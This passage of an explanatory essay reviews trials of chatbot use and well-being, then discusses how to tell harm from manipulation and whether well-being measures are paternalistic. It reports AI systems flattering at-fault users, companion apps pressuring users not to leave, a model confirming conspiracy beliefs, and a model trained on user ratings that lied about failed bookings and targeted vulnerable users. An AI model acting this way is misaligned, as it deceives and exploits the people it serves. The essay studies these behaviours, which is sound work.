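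Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends and family. If so, part of the lower score may come from people rating the same friendships more strictly. That change could still have consequences. People who used the flattering version became almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to the people close to them, and the gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than with the neutral version.

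The evidence on social satisfaction is weaker than it appears from the headline, because the researchers registered it as an exploratory measure. Of their four primary outcomes, the preference for AI advice changed, but intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people did not. The results on whether people rated themselves more highly than others were inconclusive.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabelled versions and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The flattering version was chosen by 54.6 per cent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

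This comes closer than most chatbot research to measuring choice and reported well-being together, but the two measures still come from different people. Those who chose had exchanged only three messages with each version, and nobody asked them to name a price or tracked their well-being afterwards.

Design can also increase engagement without flattery. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports a trial in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to open-ended, personal or impersonal topics, making nine groups. All nine used the chatbot, so this trial also tests influence. On average, participants became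 very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

People who used the engaging voice talked to the chatbot for 6.16 minutes a day, 42 per cent longer than the 4.35 minutes for people who used text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. The differences in loneliness were only 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

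Because the voice led people to talk for longer, adjusting for time spent means the comparison is no longer between the randomly assigned groups. The adjustment also removes any effect the voice had by lengthening conversations, which is the effect that matters most when judging engagement-driven design.

Participants who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The trial did not assign them to longer use, though, and lonely people may simply have talked more. People assigned to personal topics became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who talked about whatever they liked, whereas in Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the model more than people who discussed policy. Both results can be right, because the comparison groups differ.

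### People who already use chatbots

All of these participants talked to a chatbot because researchers asked them to. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group was the control, and it took a short break for the same reasons as in the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

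This tests the product as a whole, because these people lost everything AI assistants did for them, from drafting emails to giving advice, whether or not a company had designed it to increase use.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the control group. That group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD), and spent about as much time working. The researchers found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

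Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. About 84 per cent said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7 per cent of the treated group described turning to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. A chatbot can therefore reduce human contact just by being convenient. Loneliness also fell more among people who had held their accounts longer, but the size of the drop did not depend on how much time they spent on AI each day.

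Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness had widened to 0.16 SD. The treated group also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their lives, by 0.18 SD each, though neither difference had been significant when the break ended. They said they were using AI less than the control group, but usage records shared by some participants showed no significant difference between the groups. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered this survey, so the apparent growth in the effect may partly reflect who replied.

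The main finding is fragile. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, which barely excludes zero. The researchers registered loneliness and mood as separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. Doubling the p-value, the simplest correction, gives 0.056.

The researchers had also planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the one they found. Repeated surveys made the trial more sensitive than that, but its failure to detect an effect on mood or general well-being is still weak evidence that there was none. In the later survey, the treated group's mood was 0.08 SD better and its general well-being 0.07 SD better. The published p-values imply that both confidence intervals extend to about 0.2 SD, so the trial could have missed a gain as large as the 0.09 SD from four weeks off Facebook in 2018.

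Dropout is a further concern. Of the people assigned to a two-week break from AI, 86 per cent completed the final survey of the break, compared with 74 per cent of the control group, possibly because the treated group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the control group less than $6. Dropout would explain the whole effect only if the extra 12 per cent who left the control group had become about 0.74 SD less lonely than those who stayed, which is unlikely. But a difference of only 0.08 SD would be enough for the confidence interval to reach zero. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to account for dropout and got similar estimates.

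The trial didn't measure the smallest payment each participant would accept to stop using AI, which is its largest gap for comparing well-being with price. It only required that they be willing to stop for $40 a week. Each participant therefore valued two weeks of AI at $80 or less, but the trial can't show how much less. It also excluded everyone who would have asked for more, and these people account for much of the estimated value of generative AI.

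None of these studies took a companion app away from people who use it for company. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of such people. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Those who used the app more intensively at the start tended to do so at the end too. People with higher use at the end also spent less time with others in person and reported slightly lower well-being. The indirect links between use and well-being were only −0.02 to −0.03 SD.

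This evidence is correlational and has more than one possible explanation. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being all at once, so people who had lost touch with friends may have felt worse and turned to the app as a result. The analysis adjusted for people's earlier well-being, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, but not a change in someone's life between the two surveys. Almost two-thirds of the original group also did not answer the second survey.

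### Chatbots as company

The most favourable results come from studies that gave people a companion chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell by about seven points both with the chatbot (from 33.5 to 26.8) and with a person (from 38.4 to 31.3). It rose by five points among people who did nothing, and the three-point fall among those who watched YouTube was not statistically significant.

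The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing comprehension checks, but the results held when they added back those who had failed the question that caused most of the failures.

People also underestimated how much the chatbot would help. Before the conversation, they predicted a score of 43.6 on a combined measure of loneliness and disconnection, but afterwards they reported 34.5. In the Facebook study that Allcott and colleagues cite, people expected to feel better but felt worse. If newcomers expect too little from companions, the price they would ask to give one up could understate its value, at least for the first few conversations.

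De Freitas and colleagues followed this with a seven-day experiment in which people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day. The experiment lost 23 per cent of the chatbot group and 14 per cent of the control group. The control group spent only about a minute and a half a day answering questions, compared with about 20 minutes for the chatbot group, so the comparison doesn't separate the companion's effect from that of any other pleasant 15-minute activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes the relief from loneliness in this research as temporary and attributes it to people feeling heard.

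A trial with a more demanding comparison got a less favourable result. The University of British Columbia news release *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and others with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. At the end, only those who had texted a person were less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students reported less negative mood after talking to it than after writing.

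The trial tests the product because it compares having a chatbot with having something else. With about 100 people in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 SD or larger, so its null result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. According to the review, students in the texting group had also met their partners briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Dunn notes that students have many chances to meet people and that companions might help more isolated groups, such as elderly adults.

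The seemingly conflicting findings of De Freitas and colleagues and of Li and colleagues can be reconciled because the studies measured loneliness at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt immediately before and after a conversation, whereas Li and colleagues compared loneliness before the study with loneliness two weeks later. Li's students also felt better just after chatting. A companion could bring relief every evening that wears off by the next day, so whether a tester found a benefit would depend on when she asked.

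After Li's trial ended, students were most likely to keep texting the person, less likely to keep chatting with the bot, and least likely to keep journaling. In this case, the activity they were most likely to continue was also the one that reduced their loneliness.

Other trials of companions have had different results. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, had people either talk to a companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They found no overall difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships with friends and family. The chatbot group's wish to connect with other people rose over the first two weeks, which doesn't fit the idea that companions replace human contact.

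The review also describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who were not. This is the longest trial here and the most favourable to chatbots, but the control group knew it had received nothing, and expectations could have raised the companion group's scores. The companion's designers built it to support well-being, so its success would not show that a companion tuned to increase use does the same.

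People also act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. According to the title of Luettgau's paper, people readily follow such advice, "but it does not improve their well-being".

### The studies compared

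The table lists each study's main comparison. "Influence" means everyone had a chatbot and the researchers changed its behaviour, and "product" means they added or removed the chatbot.

| Study | What it tests | Duration | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Influence: warm or cold replies | 4 weeks | Emotional and social health | No difference, though warm replies increased wanting |
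| Ibrahim and colleagues | Influence: flattering or neutral replies | 3 weeks | Satisfaction with social contact; mood | Satisfaction lower with flattery; no difference in mood |
| Fang and colleagues | Influence: voice or text | 4 weeks | Loneliness | Slightly lower with voice, after adjusting for time spent |
| Zhao and colleagues | Product: AI assistants removed | 2 weeks | Loneliness; mood and general well-being | Loneliness lower without AI; no clear change in the rest |
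| De Freitas and colleagues | Product: companion added | 15 minutes | Loneliness at that moment | Lower with the companion |
| Li and colleagues, in the UBC release | Product: chatbot, stranger or journal | 2 weeks | Loneliness | Lower only with the stranger |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Product: companion or word games | 3 weeks | Loneliness and social health | No difference |
| Wellness companion, in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | Product: companion added | 6 weeks | Emotional and general well-being | Higher with the companion |
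| Zhang and colleagues | Neither: survey of existing users | 12 months | General well-being | Slightly lower among heavier users |

None of these studies measures both the price people put on access to a chatbot and the same people's well-being over several weeks. Kirk and colleagues came closest. In a preliminary study of 297 people, they asked what participants would pay for a month's access to the model, from £0 to £30, but participants answered straight after a conversation and no money was at stake. Adding the BDM procedure to Zhao and colleagues' design would fill this gap, although the tester would need a bigger budget to include people who want more than $40 a week.

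None of the trials compared a model that a company had trained for engagement with an otherwise identical model trained without that goal. Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, and Ibrahim and colleagues used written instructions. Both methods produced behaviour that engagement training might reward, but such training could also produce behaviour that nobody thought to imitate. A company could make this comparison by randomly assigning users to models trained with or without a signal such as the thumbs-up, and asking both groups about their lives for several months.

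Companion apps also use some techniques that no trial here has tested. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an audit in which a language model posed as a user, exchanged a few messages with each of six companion apps and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, including suggesting that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, pressing the user to answer a question, and ignoring the goodbye. The audit shows how the apps try to keep people talking, but finding out how this affects users' well-being would require a trial that randomly switches the tactics off for some of them.

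The heaviest users remain the least studied. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged about five minutes a day, and those in Kirk and colleagues' trial had one short conversation each weekday, so neither trial provides much evidence about people who spend their evenings with an AI companion. None of the trials by Kirk, Ibrahim, Fang, Zhao and their colleagues used the 0-to-10 life-satisfaction question as a primary outcome, so a tester can't convert their results into WELLBYs without guessing how loneliness or mood translates into life satisfaction.

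## Deciding whether a well-being loss shows influence against the user

In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering chatbot for three weeks ended up less satisfied with their social contact than people who used a neutral one. This is a downside of flattery, but it doesn't alone show that the chatbot worked against its users, because exams, sad films and honest doctors can also lower people's well-being without manipulating them.

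### From harm to manipulation

A tester who wants to call a loss manipulation has to support three further claims:

1. The system's behaviour causes the loss, and screen time in general doesn't account for it.
2. The behaviour works through a weakness that training or testing rewarded the system for using.
3. Users would refuse the trade if someone explained it to them.

A trial that changes only the product's behaviour can test the first claim, but a feed's ranking might do harm just by keeping people awake, as a gripping novel can. To separate the effect of extra time from the ranking's other effects, the tester can also limit use. For example, she could give half of each group unlimited use and close the app for the other half after 30 minutes a day. If the engagement ranking lowers well-being by 0.08 SD with unlimited use and by 0.02 SD with the limit, about three-quarters of the loss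 comes from the extra time. Detecting the difference of 0.06 SD would take about 8,700 people in each of the four groups, so few testers outside the companies could run such a trial.

A weakness is a tendency that people would rather not act on, such as scrolling on impulse after they have lost interest, or believing praise because it is pleasant. A system can exploit a weakness even if its makers didn't intend it to, because their reward signal or launch tests may have favoured versions that did. The tester can compare a system trained with the suspect signal to one trained without it, and check whether the well-being loss is concentrated among people who have the weakness. If everyone loses equally, regardless of their self-control or desire for praise, bad design is a more likely explanation.

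To test acceptance, the tester can tell users what the trial found and let them choose. She might say that the ranking keeps people on the app 20 minutes longer a day, partly by showing posts that make them angry, and that they feel slightly worse. Half the users should start with the ranking on and half with it off, so that she can see how many people keep whichever setting they start with. If 30 per cent of the first group and 26 per cent of the second end up with the ranking, most users reject it. The others have accepted feeling slightly worse, as Marta might if the ranking helped her class's notices reach people.

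A user's acceptance of the influence is harder to interpret when the weakness produces it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects users' comments about flattery from chatbots, one of which reads, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." Some people who saw the flattery as manipulation stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. Their choice doesn't show what most users would choose, because they had already noticed a problem. A tester could ask some people whether they accept the influence before they start using the product, and ask others several weeks into a break, when the habit is weaker.

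### Value and well-being together

Whether users value a product and whether it improves their well-being are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Well-being rises | Well-being falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Users value it** | Texting a fellow student for two weeks: students became less lonely, and they were more likely to carry on than those given a chatbot or a journal | Facebook in 2018: people wanted money to leave for four weeks, and those who left felt slightly better |
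| **Users don't value it** | Software that blocks mobile internet: well-being rose in the group assigned to it, but 201 of the 467 people who had agreed to install it never did | TikTok among American college students: on average, they would pay $24 for everyone to leave; a loss of well-being is plausible, but nobody measured it in that study |

Manipulation is easiest to suspect when users value a product that makes them feel worse, but the results in the table can't confirm it. The Facebook experiment removed the whole product, not just the ranking, and the TikTok students kept using the app because their friends did, which can happen without any manipulation by the company.

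Manipulation can also occur when well-being rises. If a company invented a security threat to get people to install a phone blocker, those people might sleep better and still have reason to object to the deception. People may also value a flattering chatbot and feel better for using it, at least on the day they use it.

### Honest bad news and pleasant flattery

Suppose Marta asks a chatbot about her new competition routine, and it correctly tells her that the routine runs two minutes over the limit. Her mood drops for the evening. In a trial that measured mood after each conversation, this chatbot would score lower than one that called the routine perfect. The chatbot caused the drop, but it didn't exploit any weakness of hers, and Marta would accept a bad evening in exchange for the information.

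Measuring later would help in this case, since Marta can cut the routine and do well, but it wouldn't always help. A person who learns that she has an incurable illness may feel worse for the rest of her life and still be glad that she knew. Honesty about each item isn't a complete defence either. A feed could exploit a frightened person by filling her evening with true reports of burglaries because she can't stop reading them.

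Flattery is the opposite counterexample. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how often 11 leading models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

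In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering model or a non-flattering one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

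This doesn't prove that the flattering model misled any particular person. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have been right. In a second experiment, 804 people read a hypothetical dispute in which they took the side of the person Reddit readers had blamed. How right they felt differed by about two points between the flattering reply and the comparison reply, but the comparison reply agreed with Reddit, so the gap combines the effects of flattery and criticism.

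The content of the replies is better evidence of influence against the user. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Someone who wants an outside opinion would probably object to that omission if they knew about it.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief that relatives and government agencies were conspiring against them, or wrote messages to a partner that the user appeared to send word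 for word. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Severe risks of distorted belief appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted, or made a moral judgement, against their own values.

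The method explains part of that last result. The classifiers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation rarely rate it highly. The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Sharma and colleagues note that users may simply like deferring to someone else. Still, a person who hasn't noticed that a belief is false has no reason to rate the conversation lower because of it, and the belief may not lower her well-being score either.

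### When well-being reports become the target

Companies that dislike the results of optimizing for clicks could instead train systems on users' reports of how they feel. But a system rewarded for good reports can get them without improving anyone's life. It can praise people just before they answer, lower their standards for a good life, or hide events that would upset them.

Suppose each version of a chatbot has a real effect on users' lives and a separate effect on how they answer the survey. The score is the sum of the two. Let *B* be the standard deviation of the real effects across versions and *F* the standard deviation of the effects on answers. If both follow bell curves centred on zero and are unrelated, a version that scores *s* has an expected real benefit of:

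*s* × *B*² / (*B*² + *F*²)

Real benefit makes up 80 per cent of a high score if *F* is half of *B*, but only 20 per cent if *F* is twice *B*. Training tends to increase *F*, because it tries far more replies than a designer would think of and may find new ways to influence the answers.

The result can be worse if the versions that flatter most also help least. With a correlation of *r* between the two effects, the expected real benefit is:

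*s* × (*B*² + *rBF*) / (*B*² + *F*² + 2*rBF*)

If *F* is twice *B* and *r* is −0.6, each extra point of score goes with a real loss of about 0.08 points. A company that chose the highest-scoring version would then expect it to make users slightly worse off.

Williams and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2024 with the simulated users described earlier. In each round, they trained the model on the conversations that these users had rated especially well or badly. Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful behaviour that its original safety training had almost entirely prevented. When simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

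Attempts to fix this worked only partly. After a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

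Later work has used emotional reports directly as the reward. *RLVER* (2025) trains a chatbot to be empathetic by having another model play the user and update an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The final score, divided by 100, is the reward. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, examined what this method teaches when some simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, as 24.6 per cent do in the original RLVER setup. They trained versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with the share of such users ranging from 0 to 50 per cent, and tested them on 1,000 Reddit posts, half by people whom readers had judged to be at fault.

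The untrained model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training without validation-seeking users left the figure at 34 to 36 per cent, and each 10-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3 to 4 points. Because the researchers changed only the mix of users, this kind of comparison can show that a system was tuned to exploit a weakness.

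The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who were not about as well as before, but it had become more likely to take anyone's side. Because it had no information about which users wanted validation, it gave more to all of them. The model trained by Williams and colleagues had clues about each user and singled out the vulnerable ones. When Zhang and colleagues gave their model each user's goal during training, it too mostly singled out the users who wanted validation.

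Asking for honesty gave at-fault posters almost no protection. Endorsement rose by 11 points among those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't. The first group had said in advance that they wanted honesty, but they were still given reassurance instead.

The users were simulated, AI judges labelled the replies, and the main experiments used one small model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial chatbots. But two human annotators checked 150 of the replies, and where they agreed with each other, the judges matched them at least 96 per cent of the time. When at-fault posters had asked for honesty, five of six publicly released models trained for empathy also endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did, though the empathy-trained models differed from the originals in other ways too.

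### Safeguards

Companies have already seen this problem with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots already in public use, reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, so a model of users' ratings learned to reward flattery. The team didn't train directly on predicted thumbs-up and used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies. This weakens the incentive to flatter but doesn't remove it, because ranking also selects replies that please users.

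Delayed surveys avoid some of this, because answers given a week later depend less on the last few minutes of a conversation. Kirk and colleagues also found that single conversations overstate how engaging people will find a warm chatbot after a month. But a false belief can last longer than a week, and if the delayed answer is used as the reward, the system has more time to influence it. When Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten conversation steps, they found no significant increase in harmful behaviour, but the training was unstable, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve. Delayed surveys are therefore safer for checking a finished system than for training it.

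A company can also keep some outcomes out of training, such as hours of sleep, meetings with friends, or answers to questions that change from one survey to the next. If reported satisfaction rises from 70 to 78 over three versions while sleep and meetings stay flat, the company should suspect that it is raising survey scores and little else. The check works only if the company uses it sparingly, because rejecting versions until one passes gradually trains the product on the check as well.

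Hiding information about the user from the system is less reliable. The system has a harder time singling out vulnerable people, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it flattered everyone more.

Outside evaluators can judge the replies themselves, provided the user's reaction doesn't influence them. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model whose instructions didn't mention agreement. About three-quarters of the effect remained, probably because the rater could see how pleased the user was. Evaluators should read the reply without the user's reaction, and use cases where the right answer is known and some users ask for honesty. Standard tests of flattery missed most of the change in the models studied by Zhang and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues.

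Evaluators also need the power to stop a launch. OpenAI admitted that it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o without a test for flattery in its launch process. It then promised to block launches over a model's behaviour even when user ratings looked good. Its own staff would make that decision, though, and an outside evaluator would have less reason to side with the ratings.

### Manipulation as a fault in the process

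Many philosophers hold that manipulation is a fault in how an influence works, whatever its effects. They disagree about what the fault is. Some say it is hiding the influence from the person, others say it is bypassing her ability to weigh reasons, and others say it is trying to give her beliefs or feelings that the influencer considers mistaken. All three accounts can explain why honest bad news wrongs nobody, and why the chatbot that lied about a booking did wrong even if the flight was later cancelled and the user had a better week at home.

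Sharma and colleagues instead define the problem by what happens to the user. For them, an interaction disempowers people to the extent that it leaves them with inaccurate beliefs, value judgements that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values. A chatbot's innocent mistake can count, and so can a false belief that makes someone happy. A lie that the user sees through immediately does not count, although it is still attempted manipulation under a process account.

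The choice matters most for systems without clear intentions. If manipulation requires someone to aim at misleading the user, a chatbot that learned to flatter from thumbs-up ratings may not count as manipulative, and neither may a company that never wanted flattery. The claim about weakness avoids this problem because it depends on what the training rewarded, which researchers can test by changing the reward. Someone who thinks intention is essential could accept all the evidence and still call the result negligence rather than manipulation.

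A practical weakness of process accounts is that small faults of this kind are everywhere. A catchy jingle and a waiter's practised smile both get round people's judgement. Well-being evidence can show which faults do enough damage to deserve attention and which users they harm. It can also direct investigators to a product whose workings they can't see, and it gives users the facts they need before anyone can ask whether they accept the trade. Even when a trial finds no change in well-being, the tester should read a sample of the conversations, because the lie about the booking would be in the text whether or not it affected anyone's score.

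## Deciding whether the well-being standard is less paternalistic

Marta's price and her ratings are both her own, so the dispute over paternalism is about which one to set aside when they conflict. People who favour well-being reports say the reports spare users an expert's opinion of their choices. People who favour choice say the expert has already intervened by deciding what to measure.

### The case that it is less paternalistic

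Under the choice-based standard, Marta can't be wrong about her own good. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, object that a standard which assumes people choose what is best for them can't help anyone check whether they do. The argument for well-being reports starts from this objection:

1. People sometimes choose badly, for instance on impulse or because they expect the wrong thing.
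2. To find those mistakes, an observer needs evidence other than the choices themselves.
3. An observer who relies on his own opinion of how people should live is being paternalistic.
4. An observer who relies on what people report about their own lives takes the evidence from them, and doesn't have to sort their choices into wise and foolish ones.

Suppose one expert considers late-night scrolling a weakness and another considers it harmless fun. Researchers can run a trial without settling that disagreement, because they only need to find out whether people who scroll late say their lives are better after a month without it.

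Some economists who reject this conclusion describe the options similarly. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, observe that anyone who separates what people choose from what is good for them must either make paternalistic judgements or find another measure of experienced well-being. Dolan and Kahneman, in *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, accept the separation and argue that preferences are unlikely to yield meaningful data on how different experiences feel.

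### Keeping choice and discarding the mistakes

Bernheim and Rangel want to avoid both options by still judging welfare by people's choices. Under their criterion, one alternative is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choices conflict, the criterion doesn't rank the two, and they accept that ambiguity.

Suppose Marta would ask for $70 to leave the app if the tester first mentioned $20, and $110 if the tester first mentioned $200. Bernheim and Rangel treat the starting number as a feature of the situation that has no bearing on her welfare. Under their criterion, keeping the app is better for her when the offer is below $70, because she always refuses it, and leaving is better when the offer is above $110, because she always accepts it. The criterion doesn't rank the two options for offers in between. It does imply that she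 would be worse off if she left for nothing, however calm she felt afterwards. Bernheim and Rangel describe it as the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice.

They also allow an analyst to discard some choices before applying it, such as those made in situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser. For example, if a company hides the setting that turns off its product's ranking, an analyst could ignore the fact that few people turn the ranking off. But she would have no such reason to ignore the choice of someone who had read the results of a trial and kept the ranking on.

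When someone's choices change over an evening, it is harder to decide which to trust. At eight o'clock Marta may choose to stop at eleven, and at eleven she may choose to carry on. Some people would trust the earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people may appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices alone can't settle the question, and that an analyst who wants to discard one must justify doing so.

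Loewenstein and Ubel doubt that analysts can supply the justification without appealing to well-being. They imagine a couple who plan to use protection during sex but don't in the heat of the moment. Brain scans are unlikely to show whether a malfunction caused the change of mind. People side with the earlier intention because they believe it will leave the couple better off in the long run, which is a judgement about well-being.

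This reply works well for impulsive choices and less well for misinformation. If Marta asked for $100 because she thought the dance class announced rehearsals only on the app, when it also emails them, a tester could identify her mistake without asking how she feels. A wrong forecast of her feelings falls in between, because it undermines her price only to the extent that she chose that price to avoid feeling worse.

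The case for respecting people's choices doesn't depend entirely on those choices being good for them, either. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) offers several possible reasons to respect choices: they may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or choice may matter for its own sake. Evidence that people feel better without Facebook counts against only the first reason. A government that overrode choices whenever it had such evidence might often make mistakes, and Marta may be entitled to decide how she spends her evenings even if she decides badly.

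The economist Robert Sugden went further in 2004 and proposed judging policies by the opportunities they give people, whether or not their preferences are coherent. By that standard, a new button for switching off the ranking benefits Marta even if she never presses it. But more options can also leave her worse off by her own account. For example, at eight o'clock she might pay to lose the opportunity to scroll at one in the morning.

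### The case that it is just as paternalistic

Someone has to decide that feelings, or life satisfaction, are what count before a well-being report can show what is good for Marta. Kahneman and his colleagues conceded in 1997 that this requires a separate value judgement. Marta did not make that judgement; she answered a question the tester chose. In the 2018 Facebook trial, the choice of question could have decided the result.

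Marta may also have known that she would be calmer without the app and wanted to keep it anyway. If so, she made no mistake, and taking the app away because of her ratings overrides a choice she understands and stands by. Loewenstein and Ubel call it strongly paternalistic to give people what researchers have found makes them happy.

Smith and colleagues asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, to imagine that they had ten years left to live. The median person would give up 18 months of that time to have normal bowel function, although patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. In studies of people on kidney dialysis, many said they would give up more than half their remaining years for working kidneys. A policy based only on mood would put a very low value on preventing either condition.

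The patients might have been less happy than they claimed, or they might have used the scale differently from healthy people. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a test of the second possibility, in which people with and without diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, such as dandruff, a long commute and an unpleasant boss. The two groups used the scale in the same way, so the patients' higher ratings of life with their own illness probably reflected real adaptation.

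People still want to avoid these conditions when they know they would adapt. In another experiment, participants rated life with paraplegia or an amputation more highly once they had thought about how their feelings after past events had faded. But this had no significant effect on how much life expectancy they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. Similarly, after a month off Facebook, people in the 2018 trial asked for only modestly less money to stay off it.

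A supporter of well-being reports can reasonably attribute some of this to the focusing illusion, people's tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Asking patients about a colostomy makes them concentrate on it, and asking Marta to imagine a month without her app could inflate her price in the same way. The exercise about past events may have corrected people's forecasts without removing this bias. The sacrifices were also hypothetical. Almost everyone agrees that healthy kidneys are better than dialysis, but there is no similar agreement about Facebook.

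Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine, removes forecasting errors. The machine would give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life, and once inside you would believe they were real. If only experience mattered, you should plug in. Many people say they wouldn't, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Nozick concluded that something besides experience matters to us.

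One reply is that people may refuse to enter the experience machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they have. To separate these motives, a philosopher can ask whether you would leave if you learned that you were already in the machine. Anyone who would stay in whichever life they already had is showing a preference for the familiar. But a person who would leave, knowing that real life would feel worse, is a counterexample to the view that only feelings count.

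The thought experiment matters most when a product raises well-being. A companion chatbot can make someone feel listened to every evening, and she may still care that nobody is listening. She isn't deceived the way Nozick's user is, because she knows she is talking to software. But a test showing that she felt better with the companion would not show whether she thought it was good for her.

### Whether life satisfaction solves the problem

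One way to meet these objections is to let each person decide what a good life is. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction theories* argues that life satisfaction is the only kind of account on which you decide what makes your life go well. On a theory based on pleasure, Marta's calm evenings count in her favour whether or not she cares about calm. With life satisfaction, she can take the news, the class page and her friends into account, and give each as much weight as she likes. (The essay nevertheless rejects the view that people's own judgements settle the matter.)

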